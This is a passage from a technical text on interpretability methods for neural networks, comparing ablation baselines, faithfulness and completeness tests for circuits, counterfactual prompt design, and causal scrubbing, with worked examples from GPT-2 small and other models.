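Those four heads would be the obvious candidates to take over when the main heads fail. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all eight by measuring each head's total indirect effect before and after noising the three name movers. The increase is the head's cross-interaction with the name movers as a group.

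| Head | Behaves like a name mover | Effect with name movers intact | Cross-interaction with name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Yes | +0.113 | −0.015 |
| 10.1 | Yes | +0.110 | +0.017 |
| 9.0 | Yes | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| 10.6 | Yes | +0.177 | +0.097 |
| 9.7 | No | +0.336 | +0.028 |
| 11.9 | No | +0.045 | +0.066 |
| 10.2 | No | +0.052 | +0.260 |
| 11.2 | No | −0.359 | +0.596 |

When the main heads are not working, head 10.6 has a noticeably larger effect, but the other three name-mover-like heads barely change. The largest changes occur in heads that don't behave like name movers. The effect of head 10.2 grows from 0.05 to 0.31, and head 11.2 switches from harming the answer to helping it.

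These results don't directly contradict the original selection. Wang and colleagues measured each head's direct effect and used average activations for the ablation, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues included effects through later components and took activations from paired prompts. A head's effect could also exceed a threshold after the ablation without having grown. But the results weaken the description of these three heads as backups for the name movers. Each head's negative interaction with its bypass suggested redundancy, but that redundancy must involve something other than the three main name movers.

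Cross-interactions with harmful heads are also easy to misread. Negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 once S-inhibition head 8.6 is noised. Their cross-interaction is +0.63, the same sign as in an OR gate, even though the two heads are not substitutes and about half of the reduction from 10.7 depends on 8.6 working. Distinguishing this dependence from redundancy requires checking the signs of the separate effects as well as the cross-interaction.

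### Faithfulness as a joint effect

The usual test of a circuit is itself a joint replacement. If C is the circuit and C̄ is everything outside it, a researcher replaces C̄ and measures how much of the behaviour disappears:

F = Y(∅) − Y(C̄).

The shortfall F is 0 for a perfectly faithful circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that F is the total indirect effect of C̄, the components outside the circuit, treated as one large component. It includes the single effect of each outside component and all the cross-interactions among them. A shortfall near 0 could mean that the outside components do nothing, that their effects cancel, or that the circuit can perform their functions.

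They measured three joint effects on the 1,000 IOI prompt pairs they had used for single heads.

| Heads ablated | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 118 heads outside the circuit | 1.44 |
| The 26 heads in the circuit | 4.75 |
| All 144 heads | 3.68 |

Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts do not explain it. The cross-interaction between the circuit and the remaining heads is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when calculated from unrounded values.

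The outside heads help when the circuit is intact, since ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed, ablating them raises the difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. Neither gate describes this relationship. In an AND gate, removing the circuit would shrink the outside heads' effect to 0, but here the effect changes sign.

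Shapley averaging would give the outside heads (1.44 − 1.08)/2 = 0.18 and the circuit about 3.50. These add up to the correct total of 3.68, but 0.18 makes the outside heads look almost irrelevant, even though they have a substantial effect both with and without the circuit.

The faithfulness test measures the outside heads only while the circuit is intact. Wang and colleagues' completeness test goes further by removing some set K of heads from both the circuit and the full model and comparing what remains. The difference between the two outputs is

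Y(K) − Y(K ∪ C̄) = F + x(K, C̄),

where x(K, C̄) is the cross-interaction between K and everything outside the circuit, with each treated as a single component. The test therefore looks for parts of the circuit that interact strongly with what the circuit leaves out. If K is the whole circuit, the figures above give 1.44 − 2.52 = −1.08.

In the OR network, a circuit containing only M₁ has F = 0. If K is M₁, the full network still gives 1 through M₂, while the circuit gives 0. This difference of 1 comes entirely from cross-interaction, and it reveals the missing mediator. In a real network, the number of possible sets K doubles with each component added to the circuit, so researchers can test only a few of them.

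Chen and colleagues use a test of completeness that takes less computation: they remove the whole circuit and measure how badly the model then performs. They show that the smallest faithful circuit keeps every edge of each AND gate and sum, but only one edge of each OR gate. Removing that circuit leaves the other OR edges in place, so they can still support the task. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, they compared circuits found by noising with circuits of the same size found by noising and denoising together. Removing the combined circuits did more damage, as one would expect if they included more of the redundant edges. The two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, so comparing faithfulness scores alone would not have identified the more complete one.

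## How the choice of baseline changes the effect

Every ablation puts some value in the component's place, and changing that value can reverse which component looks important. Suppose that a network computes

Y = P + 2Q,

where P is 10 on every prompt, and Q is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the counterfactual one. The output is 12 on the clean prompt and 8 on the counterfactual one. Setting P to zero on the clean prompt lowers the output by 10, while setting Q to zero lowers it by only 2. Taking each value from the counterfactual prompt instead gives P an effect of 0 and Q an effect of 4. Replacing each component with its mean over the two prompts gives P an effect of 0 and Q an effect of 2.

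All of these results are correct. The output could not reach 12 without P's contribution, but P does not cause any of the difference between the two outputs.

### What each baseline measures

An ablation on the clean prompt compares Y(a) with the outcome when the component has another value. In the table, X is a prompt drawn at random from the task, and E is the average over all random quantities.

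| Baseline | Quantity | Kind of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Y(a) − Y(a, 0) | Controlled |
| Mean | Y(a) − Y(a, m̄), where m̄ = E[M(X)] | Controlled |
| Paired counterfactual prompt | Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) | Natural (total indirect effect) |
| Random prompt | Y(a) − E[Y(a, M(X))] | Average over controlled effects |
| Gaussian replacement | Y(a) − E[Y(a, G)], where G is a normal random variable | Average over controlled effects |
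| Fitted constant | Y(a) − Y(a, m\*), where m\* minimises a loss | Controlled |

The paired counterfactual gives a natural effect because M(a′) is the value the component would take if the prompt changed to a′. A researcher who uses zero, a mean or a fitted constant instead imposes a value that the component might not take on any prompt. Papers use "resample ablation" for both the paired and the random version, although only the paired version measures a natural effect.

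**Zero.** Zeroing a component's output deletes its contribution to the residual stream, but zero need not be a neutral value for the layers that read the stream. Those layers may have learned to expect a constant contribution like P. A researcher can separate this constant from the response to the prompt by ablating on both prompts and subtracting:

[Y(a) − Y(a, m)] − [Y(a′) − Y(a′, m)] = total effect − CDE(m).

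Zeroing P lowers the output by 10 on each prompt, so the difference is 0. Zeroing Q lowers the clean output by 2 and raises the counterfactual output by 2, so the difference is 4. These match the natural effects because the example has no interaction. In general, the difference also includes the reference interaction, which depends on m.

The effect under mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Averaging over clean prompts alone sets Q to 1, which has no effect, while averaging over counterfactual prompts alone sets it to −1, which has an effect of 4. In a network with nonlinear layers, mean ablation can also produce an effect for a component whose actual values all give the same output. For example, if the output were Q², it would be 1 on both prompts, but the mean of Q over both prompts is 0, so mean ablation would give an effect of 1.

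**Gaussian noise.** Some studies replace an activation with random noise. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), for example, draws replacements from a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation as the component's activations. Meng and colleagues' factual-recall experiment instead added the noise to the prompt's embeddings. If ã is the noised prompt, restoring one activation measures

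E[Y(ã, M(a)) − Y(ã)].

This has the form of a pure indirect effect, but no text produces the embeddings in ã. The scale of the noise is also part of the effect's definition.

**Fitted constant.** Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, choose the constant that keeps the ablated model as close as possible to the original:

m\* = the value of m that minimises E[L(Y(X, m), Y(X))],

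where L is a loss such as the KL divergence between the two outputs. They find m\* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean, and they report the remaining loss as the component's importance. In the example, with squared error as the loss and the two prompts equally common, the best constants are 10 for P and 0 for Q. The remaining losses are 0 and 4.

### Designing the counterfactual prompt

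Patching misses components whose activations are the same on both prompts, so the counterfactual prompt determines which parts of a mechanism an experiment can find. The clean IOI prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and researchers can alter its names in several ways.

| Names in the counterfactual prompt | Which name occurs twice | Signal about the repetition |
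|---|---|---|
| John and Mary; Mary gave | The second in the list, as before | Same position, different name |
| Mary and John; Mary gave | The first in the list | Different position, different name |
| Mary and John; Susan gave | None | Absent |
| Alice and Peter; Susan gave | None | Absent |

Swapping the two names throughout, as in the first row, leaves the repetition in the same place, so the induction heads still signal that the second name in the list has occurred again. In Wang and colleagues' account, this position signal matters more than the repeated name itself, so the swap should hide most of the induction heads' effect. The name movers' effect still appears because they now copy "John" instead of "Mary".

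A prompt with three unrelated names has no repetition for the induction heads to signal. Noising head 5.5 with activations from such a prompt had the second-largest total indirect effect of any head. A researcher who used only the full swap could wrongly conclude that the model barely relies on induction heads for this task, because the full swap holds their main signal constant.

*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) uses the design in the third row, which changes only the second "John". This removes the repetition but leaves both candidate answers in the prompt. Denoising head 5.5 could therefore steer the name movers towards "Mary" here, although it had almost no effect with three unrelated names.

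A counterfactual can also fail to remove the information it is meant to remove. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studies a transformer that proposes formulas to fit data. Replacing all the components' activations should have stopped the model from proposing the sine operator, but the model still ranked sine highly. It also kept proposing addition and multiplication, which were so common in its training data that it defaulted to them. When the total effect is this small, patching individual components reveals little about how the model chose the operator. The paper therefore recommends checking that a replacement disrupts the behaviour before searching for a circuit.

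Several counterfactuals that remove the same information can lead to much the same mechanism. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, tested this with ESM-3, a model trained on protein sequences. Each protein contained two copies of a segment. The researchers masked one amino acid, and the model had to recover it from the other copy. To make a counterfactual, they corrupted that other copy in one of four ways:

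- replacing each amino acid with its closest evolutionary substitute
- replacing amino acids with their least likely substitutes
- shuffling their order
- masking them.

They also corrupted an unrelated segment at the same distance from the masked copy. This did much less damage, which showed that the model was relying on the repeat rather than reacting to corrupted text in general. Changing only 20% of the repeat had a weaker effect than changing all of it, so they left the 20% version out of the circuit comparison.

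The closest-substitute counterfactual gave the smallest circuits, which needed about 14% of the components to reach 85% faithfulness on identical repeats and about 17% on repeats with mutations. The other counterfactuals mostly recovered these components and added more. Circuits found with one counterfactual also remained comparably faithful when evaluated with another. Pomerants and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual affected the size of the circuit more than the mechanism.

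The agreement was weaker for individual neurons. Shuffling recovered 83% of the neurons found with close substitutes, but only 73.5% of those the researchers had matched to biological concepts. All four counterfactuals destroy the same source of information, the second copy, so the study supports varying the method used to remove it. This doesn't imply that the IOI designs in the table are interchangeable, because they remove different information.

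### Activations outside the normal range

An ablation can put a network into a state that no prompt produces, and its later layers may then behave in ways they never do on real text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose the natural activations of two neurons fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are on its edge. Patching the second coordinate of (0, r) into (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle, about 1.41r from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that exhaustive patching of this kind leaves the natural region for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

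The same can happen when a researcher inserts a head's counterfactual output into a clean run. The head's output and the activations that bypass the head each occur on a real prompt, but they may never occur together. A natural indirect effect is therefore "natural" only in how the component gets its value, and the network as a whole can still be in a state that no real prompt produces.

Grant and colleagues also tested three methods that change directions or features within an activation. With each method, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two natural samples differed from each other. This difference does not by itself invalidate an experiment. For example, if the next layer multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. The difference matters when it activates a pathway that natural inputs do not.

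Their example is a network that reads four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and computes

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄).

The network chooses class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

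| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Altered B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Mean of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Both altered activations produce A, so the intervention appears to work, but one of them produces A only through u₃, which is inactive on every natural input. That result doesn't show how the network normally recognises A through u₁ and u₂. The last row extends their example to mean ablation. The average of the two A activations counts as B, although each of them counts as A.

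The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a context variable. The altered activation still gives A when that variable is below 0.75, so a researcher who tested only those values would miss the problem. Between 0.75 and 1 it gives C, although no natural activation would do so in that range.

Grant and colleagues reduced the problem by penalising altered activations that strayed from natural ones. In an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty did this without reducing accuracy. They stress that a smaller departure does not guarantee that every silent pathway stays silent, and that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim. Activating u₃ is harmful to a claim about how the network recognises A, but a researcher testing what u₃ can do would want to activate it.

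### The case for a fitted constant

Li and Janson argue that one baseline is better than the others for measuring importance. An ablation can damage performance by deleting information about the prompt and by inserting misleading information, which they call spoofing. For example, an activation from another prompt may make the model treat "Mary" as "Alice", or may contradict the rest of the network and leave later layers with an incoherent state. If importance means how much the model depends on a component's information, only deletion should count.

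Replacing a component with a constant removes everything it conveys about the individual prompt, and the fitted constant does this with the lowest possible loss. Any random baseline that is independent of the prompt is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is an average of their losses and cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In the example, replacing Q with its value on a random prompt leaves the output unchanged half the time and changes it by 4 otherwise, so the expected squared loss is 8, compared with 4 for the fitted constant. Li and Janson attribute the excess entirely to spoofing.

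The table compares baselines for the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, with unrelated names in the counterfactual prompts. For the median component, the middle column gives the fitted-constant loss as a percentage of the loss under each baseline.

| Baseline | Fitted-constant loss relative to this baseline | Rank correlation with paired counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
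| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Paired counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Fitted constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, most of the loss under zero, mean or random replacement was therefore avoidable. The ranking from fitted constants was also closest to the ranking from paired counterfactuals. The zero-ablation ranking was furthest from the paired-counterfactual ranking, as one would expect if some components resemble P.

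The gap was larger for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges kept, the best circuit under fitted constants had 32% less loss than the best under paired counterfactuals, 62% less than under means and 88% less than under random prompts. The advantage over means and random prompts partly follows from the proof, since the constants are fitted to minimise the same loss being compared. The comparison with paired counterfactuals is more informative. A counterfactual prompt shares its template and most of its words with the clean one, so its activations keep some useful information that a constant lacks. Their higher loss suggests that they also carry more misleading information.

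Fitted constants also made the hand-found IOI circuit look much better. With them, the best circuit of the same size had 29% less loss than the hand-found one, while with the other baselines, automated searches found smaller circuits with 84–85% less loss. Li and Janson take this as evidence that spoofing had made a good circuit look bad. The constants may instead have compensated for parts the circuit lacked, since they were fitted by gradient descent to make that circuit match the model.

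The baseline also affects where facts appear to be located, as Zhang and Nanda had already shown by comparing noise with swapped subjects. Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings in GPT-2 XL with a constant instead of adding noise. They fitted the constant on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest. Restoring attention layers 30–34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while the highest recovery for any five-layer window with noise was 20.2%. In windows centred on layers 15–23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. The constant therefore concentrated the measured effect in fewer layers, though this does not necessarily make the result more accurate.

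### Baselines compared on trained models

Whether a circuit passes a faithfulness test can depend on the baseline. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) scored the same circuits using means, paired counterfactuals and fitted constants as baselines. In one task, a small four-layer transformer without MLPs had to complete a Python docstring with the next argument name. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model's average performance.

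| Docstring circuit | Mean | Paired counterfactual | Fitted constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 8 heads | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| ACDC, 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| ACDC, 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| EAP-IG, 500 edges | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

A different circuit comes closest to 1 in each column. The hand-found circuit scores close to 1 under means and fitted constants but has the lowest score under paired counterfactuals. On prompts that the full model answered correctly, this circuit gave the same answer 77.1% of the time with means but only 47.2% of the time with counterfactual activations, so its lower score is not just an effect of how the score is normalised.

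The IOI circuit's faithfulness was 0.956 with means, 0.906 with fitted constants and 0.644 with paired counterfactuals. But on prompts where GPT-2 small chose the wrong name, the circuit reproduced 40.6% of the errors with counterfactuals, compared with 15.2% with means and 10.0% with fitted constants. Zhang and colleagues had fitted those constants to match the model's full output distribution. Because the model rarely makes mistakes on this task, a circuit can have a low average loss and still reproduce few of them.

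Senthil Kumar's *Circuit Condensation* reports the most extreme failures. The method trains a small set of additional weights so that a model can perform a task through fewer connections, and the removed connections carry activations from counterfactual prompts. With this counterfactual baseline, the smallest accepted docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B had median accuracies of at least 0.97. Under mean ablation, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B both scored 0.00. Guessing among the four argument names would score 0.25, so the mean activations seem to have pushed the models towards wrong answers.

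A 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B, which keeps 5.7% of the model's edges, still scored 0.92. The Gemma circuit keeps 1.8% and the larger Llama's keeps 2.5%. This fits Senthil Kumar's suggestion that sensitivity grows with the share of edges replaced. The additional training does not seem to cause the sensitivity, since circuits in the unmodified models were similarly sensitive when researchers replaced a comparable share. Senthil Kumar also notes that Joseph Miller and colleagues reported in 2024 sensitivity to the choice of intervention.

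Other experiments found close agreement between baselines. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits for six tasks from five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. They compared zero ablation with replacement by means taken at each token position over the counterfactual prompts. For circuits of attention heads and MLPs, the accuracy drops under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on how they found the circuit, but at least 0.97 for a smaller set of neurons that recurred in at least 75% of examples.

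These results are compatible with Senthil Kumar's because the two studies replaced different parts of the network. Li and Subramani removed the circuit and left most of the model running normally, whereas Senthil Kumar kept the circuit and replaced nearly everything else. Agreement between baselines when the circuit is removed is therefore weak evidence that the circuit would pass the second kind of test whichever baseline is used. Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since replacing activations with zeros or means can disrupt a model in different ways and still produce the same number of wrong answers.

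Different baselines can give the same result when a few heads have a distinct function. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts whose examples teach a model to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads responsible for the extra one made the model return to ordinary addition, whether the replacement was zeros, means from 100 ordinary addition prompts or values specific to each prompt. In all three cases, accuracy on the altered sums fell to 0% and accuracy on ordinary sums rose to 100%. Because the model could still add correctly, general damage is unlikely to explain the loss of the altered behaviour.

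Sometimes the choice of baseline matters less than whether heads are ablated one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested how well different rankings separate the backup heads in the IOI circuit from other heads, with a score of 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with random activations, 0.699 with Gaussian replacements and 0.753 with means. The paper's method, which measures heads conditionally on other ablations, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four baselines.

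Differences between baselines also need to be tested directly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports a result on subject–verb agreement that was statistically significant with resample ablation but not with zero or mean ablation. When resample ablation was compared directly with the other two in Pythia-410m, neither difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Zero ablation had also reduced the circuits' accuracy to between 0.33 and 0.51, which left little room to detect an effect.

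### Whether one baseline is best

The dispute over which baseline is best is about what "importance" means. In the example, replacing Q with its counterfactual value lowers the output by 4. Moving Q from 1 to 0 lowers it by 2, and moving Q from 0 to −1 lowers it by another 2. Li and Janson would count the second loss as spoofing, since it comes from inserting the opposite signal. In mediation analysis, the full loss of 4 is the effect of Q, because changing the prompt lowers the output by 4, all of it through Q.

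The fitted constant is the best baseline for Li and Janson's question of how well the model could perform without the component's information. It also works on tasks where nobody can construct a suitable counterfactual prompt. But its value still depends on which loss we choose and which prompts we average it over. If the task contained only clean prompts, the best constant for Q would be 1, and Q would have no importance.

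A paired counterfactual is the right baseline for explaining why the model answers two prompts differently. Zero ablation is right for someone who plans to delete a component from the network, and P matters most under it. If they can add a constant to the next layer to make up for the deletion, the fitted constant is the right baseline again, and P no longer matters.

A claim about a component's importance should therefore name the baseline and the prompts that supply it. For example, "Q matters more than P" can be judged true or false only once it is completed, as in "Q explains more of the difference between these two prompts than P does." Claiming that a component matters under any replacement requires evidence from several baselines, as in the study of altered addition. Senthil Kumar makes a narrower claim in *Circuit Condensation*. The paper's edge counts describe circuits that work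 while the other connections carry counterfactual activations, and Senthil Kumar states that these counts do not imply the circuits would work with everything else set to zero.

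## Causal scrubbing as randomised path interventions

In causal scrubbing, the claim being tested determines which activations researchers can swap in, whereas most kinds of ablation use a baseline chosen separately from the claim. Suppose a head matters only because it detects whether a name occurs twice. If a prompt repeats a name, replacing the head's activation with one from any other prompt that repeats a name should leave the model's behaviour intact. Researchers make the replacements that a hypothesis permits throughout the network in the same run and measure how much worse the model performs. Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022).

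### From a hypothesis to replacements

The behaviour to explain is an average, E[f(X)], where X is a random input from a dataset and f usually computes the model's loss. A hypothesis has three parts:

- G, a graph of the network's computation, which must give the same result as f on every input
- I, an interpretation graph, which is a simpler algorithm whose nodes compute features that a person can name
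- c, a mapping from each node of I to its own node of G, which preserves the connections between nodes.

The mapping implies only that two inputs with the same feature value are interchangeable at the corresponding node. It does not specify how the node's activation encodes the feature.

In Redwood Research's example, the input contains three numbers, and components A, B and C feed a component D. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks the second number in the same way, and D checks whether either condition holds. C and the third number do not matter. If the reference input is (5, 6, 7), the algorithm works backwards from the output:

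1. For D, draw a random input that agrees with the reference on D's feature, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. For A, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on A's feature, such as (4, 1, 9). For B, draw one that agrees on B's feature, such as (2, 3, 5).
3. For C, draw any input at all, such as (1, 9, 2).
4. Give A the first number from (4, 1, 9), and take its other two numbers from another random input. Do the same for B with the second number from (2, 3, 5).
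5. Run the components on these inputs and score the output against the reference input's label.

If the hypothesis is right, D still finds that one of the numbers is greater than 3. Repeating the procedure with many reference inputs gives the average scrubbed loss, which researchers usually convert into a share of loss recovered:

share recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original).

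L_random is the loss of a deliberately uninformative baseline, such as the same model with shuffled labels. The share is 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged. The share can be negative or exceed 100%, so it is not a true fraction.

### The scrubbed output as an average over paths

In the example, A, B and C all process different inputs, and A itself reads from two. An activation may therefore need several values at once. The tree used in path patching allows this by giving every path its own copy of the input. If G_T(x₁, …, x_k) is the tree's output, then G_T(x, …, x) = f(x), and

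scrubbed expectation = E[G_T(X₁, …, X_k)].

The hypothesis determines the joint distribution of X₁ to X_k. A path-specific effect uses the same function but sets every copy to either a or a′. Causal scrubbing therefore averages over many path interventions, each of which can involve more than two prompts. The amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation graph, because the algorithm visits a node once for each path from it to the output.

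Suppose a single mediator M matters only through a feature C of the prompt X. Causal scrubbing draws X′ at random from the prompts with C(X′) = C(X) and computes Y(X, M(X′)). A natural effect in mediation analysis instead takes the mediator's value from one paired prompt, chosen because it differs from X in a relevant way.

The scrubbed value has the same form as the randomised interventional draw G(a), with prompts in place of patients. Causal scrubbing measures the gap between the averages of Y(a, G(a)) and Y(a), which shows how much the average output depends on anything in M that C does not capture. The same gap can keep randomised interventional effects from adding up to the ordinary total effect.

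Chan and colleagues prove that scrubbing preserves the joint distribution of the features entering each node of the interpretation graph, and otherwise makes the inputs as random as possible. They prefer this to zero or mean ablation because the hypothesis is usually that a component carries no relevant information, not that the network could do without its output. But a large loss may partly reflect what Li and Janson call spoofing, so it does not show how much the network depended on the information that scrubbing removed.

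### Why independent draws matter

Suppose that M₁ and M₂ are both 1 on half of all inputs and both −1 on the other half, and that

Y = (M₁ − M₂)².

The two mediators always match, so Y is always 0. Replacing both with their values from a single other input keeps them equal, so Y stays at 0. If researchers instead draw the two values from separate inputs, the mediators match half the time, making Y 0, and differ half the time, making Y 4, so Y averages 2.

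In both experiments, each mediator has its usual distribution, 1 half the time and −1 half the time, but only the shared draw preserves the relationship between them. The two experiments therefore test different claims. The shared draw tests the true claim that M₁ and M₂ together carry no information that affects the output, while separate draws test the false claim that one could change M₁ without regard to M₂. A paired counterfactual in which both signs flip gives yet another result, with Y rising to 4 when M₁ alone is noised and staying at 0 when both are.

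By default, causal scrubbing uses one random input for all the unimportant parents of a node, and separate random inputs for different nodes. A hypothesis that leaves out both M₁ and M₂ would therefore pass if they feed directly into Y. Researchers can also write the hypothesis so that it requires a separate random input for each unimportant parent. Redwood Research considers both versions reasonable, and the second more specific because it permits more replacements.

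Separate draws can also make a model look better. If the loss is Y = (M₁ + M₂)², the original loss is always 4, but independent draws reduce its average to 2. Both mediators contribute to the same error, and scrubbing breaks the correlation between them that made the error large.

Chan and colleagues criticise zero and mean ablation for taking a model outside its normal range, but drawing M₁ and M₂ independently can do this too, for example by combining M₁ = 1 with M₂ = −1.

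### Balanced parentheses

The first of two tests in 2022 used a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. Redwood Research's hypothesis about it combined three claims:

- Claim 1: heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses and starts with an opening one. Head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative.
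- Claim 2: heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first parenthesis's position, where head 0.0 has written the proportion of opening parentheses along a particular direction.
- Claim 3: head 2.1 relies on a separate check of the depth at every position.

The original loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a classifier that always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. The last column gives the share of loss recovered, recalculated so that this classifier's loss counts as 0% recovered.

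| Claims tested | Scrubbed loss | Share recovered, shuffled labels | Share recovered, constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 48% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 8% |
| 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | −19% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.22 | 72% | −113% |

The full hypothesis thus recovers 72% of the loss by one standard and does worse than a constant guess by the other. The constant guess is a harsh comparison because the scrubbed model remains very confident, so each mistake adds a lot to its loss. The scrubbed model still classified 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". The difference between the columns shows that the percentage of loss recovered means little unless the reader knows which baseline counts as zero.

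A high share can also come from a wrong feature that correlates with the right one. An earlier version of claim 1 left out the check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis but still recovered 88%.

Drawing values independently also inflated one result. In an earlier version of claim 3, the researchers replaced everything that head 2.1 read at a given position with values from a single input, and recovered 77%. When they split this information into parts and drew several of them separately, they recovered 84%, although the hypothesis had become more specific. They concluded that the gain was not legitimate because the more specific hypothesis also permits drawing the parts together, which gives 77% again.

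### Induction heads

The companion post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the second test, which used a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers selected tokens after which induction tends to help. Running the two induction heads on a different text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The shares below are fractions of this 0.053 increase, so their zero point differs from that of the shares for parentheses.

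The researchers tested the standard account, in which only the keys depend on a previous-token head, and then relaxed it in stages.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other layer 0 heads, with attention patterns from the other text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
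| Also the previous-token head and heads that attend to repeated tokens, left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but for queries, some heads always attend to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The researchers preferred the last hypothesis to the one that recovered 91%, because it specifies more of what the layer 0 heads do. The standard account performed poorly, as it did when Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a similar model with path patching.

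The separate tests of the standard account fell short by 49, 21 and 10 percentage points, a total of 80, but the joint test fell short by 65. The three replacements therefore interact, with a cross-interaction of −15 points. For the later hypotheses, the sum of the separate shortfalls is within three points of the joint shortfall.

In these experiments, the researchers paired each text with one other text and took every replacement from it instead of drawing each one independently, so all the unimportant paths carried the same a′. In effect, this is path patching with a randomly chosen counterfactual prompt. The experiments show which paths the induction heads use, but they do not test what happens when those paths carry unrelated inputs.

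One ACDC author names causal scrubbing as an inspiration for that later edge-search algorithm, and describes ACDC as a way to develop hypotheses that scrubbing can then test. *Structural Causal Models (Pearl Causal Hierarchy)*, a page from a toolkit for checking circuit claims, lists scripts for causal scrubbing and activation patching.

### What a pass establishes

A hypothesis passes if scrubbing leaves the average loss about the same, but this can happen even if the hypothesis omits important components. Suppose that components contribute additively to the loss, and that one head lowers the mean loss by 0.3 while another raises it by 0.3. If a hypothesis wrongly leaves out both, scrubbing the first adds 0.3 to the loss and scrubbing the second subtracts 0.3, so the mean loss doesn't change and the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

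Errors can also cancel across inputs. In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) built a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. They tested the false hypothesis that the program ignores this number. Replacing it with a random 1 or −1 makes the answer exactly right a quarter of the time, 4 too high a quarter of the time, and 2 too high otherwise. The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

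Scrubbing worked well when the original program made no errors. Scheurer and colleagues took a program that adds four digits in a fixed order and tested one hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders. Orders equivalent to the program's own left the loss near 0, and hypotheses that got more of the intermediate sums wrong had higher losses. Cancellation is more likely when the original model performs poorly, because scrubbing can then improve some of its answers.

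Comparing outputs one input at a time would catch the error in the first program. Half the scrubbed answers differ from the original ones by 2, so the average absolute change is 1 even though the average loss does not change. Chan and colleagues compared averages so that a hypothesis would not have to explain noise. If a model's behaviour is partly random interference, matching every output would require an account of that interference, even if it has no bearing on why the model performs well. Average loss can be enough to test a claim about overall performance, but a claim about how the model reaches particular answers requires comparing outputs on each input.

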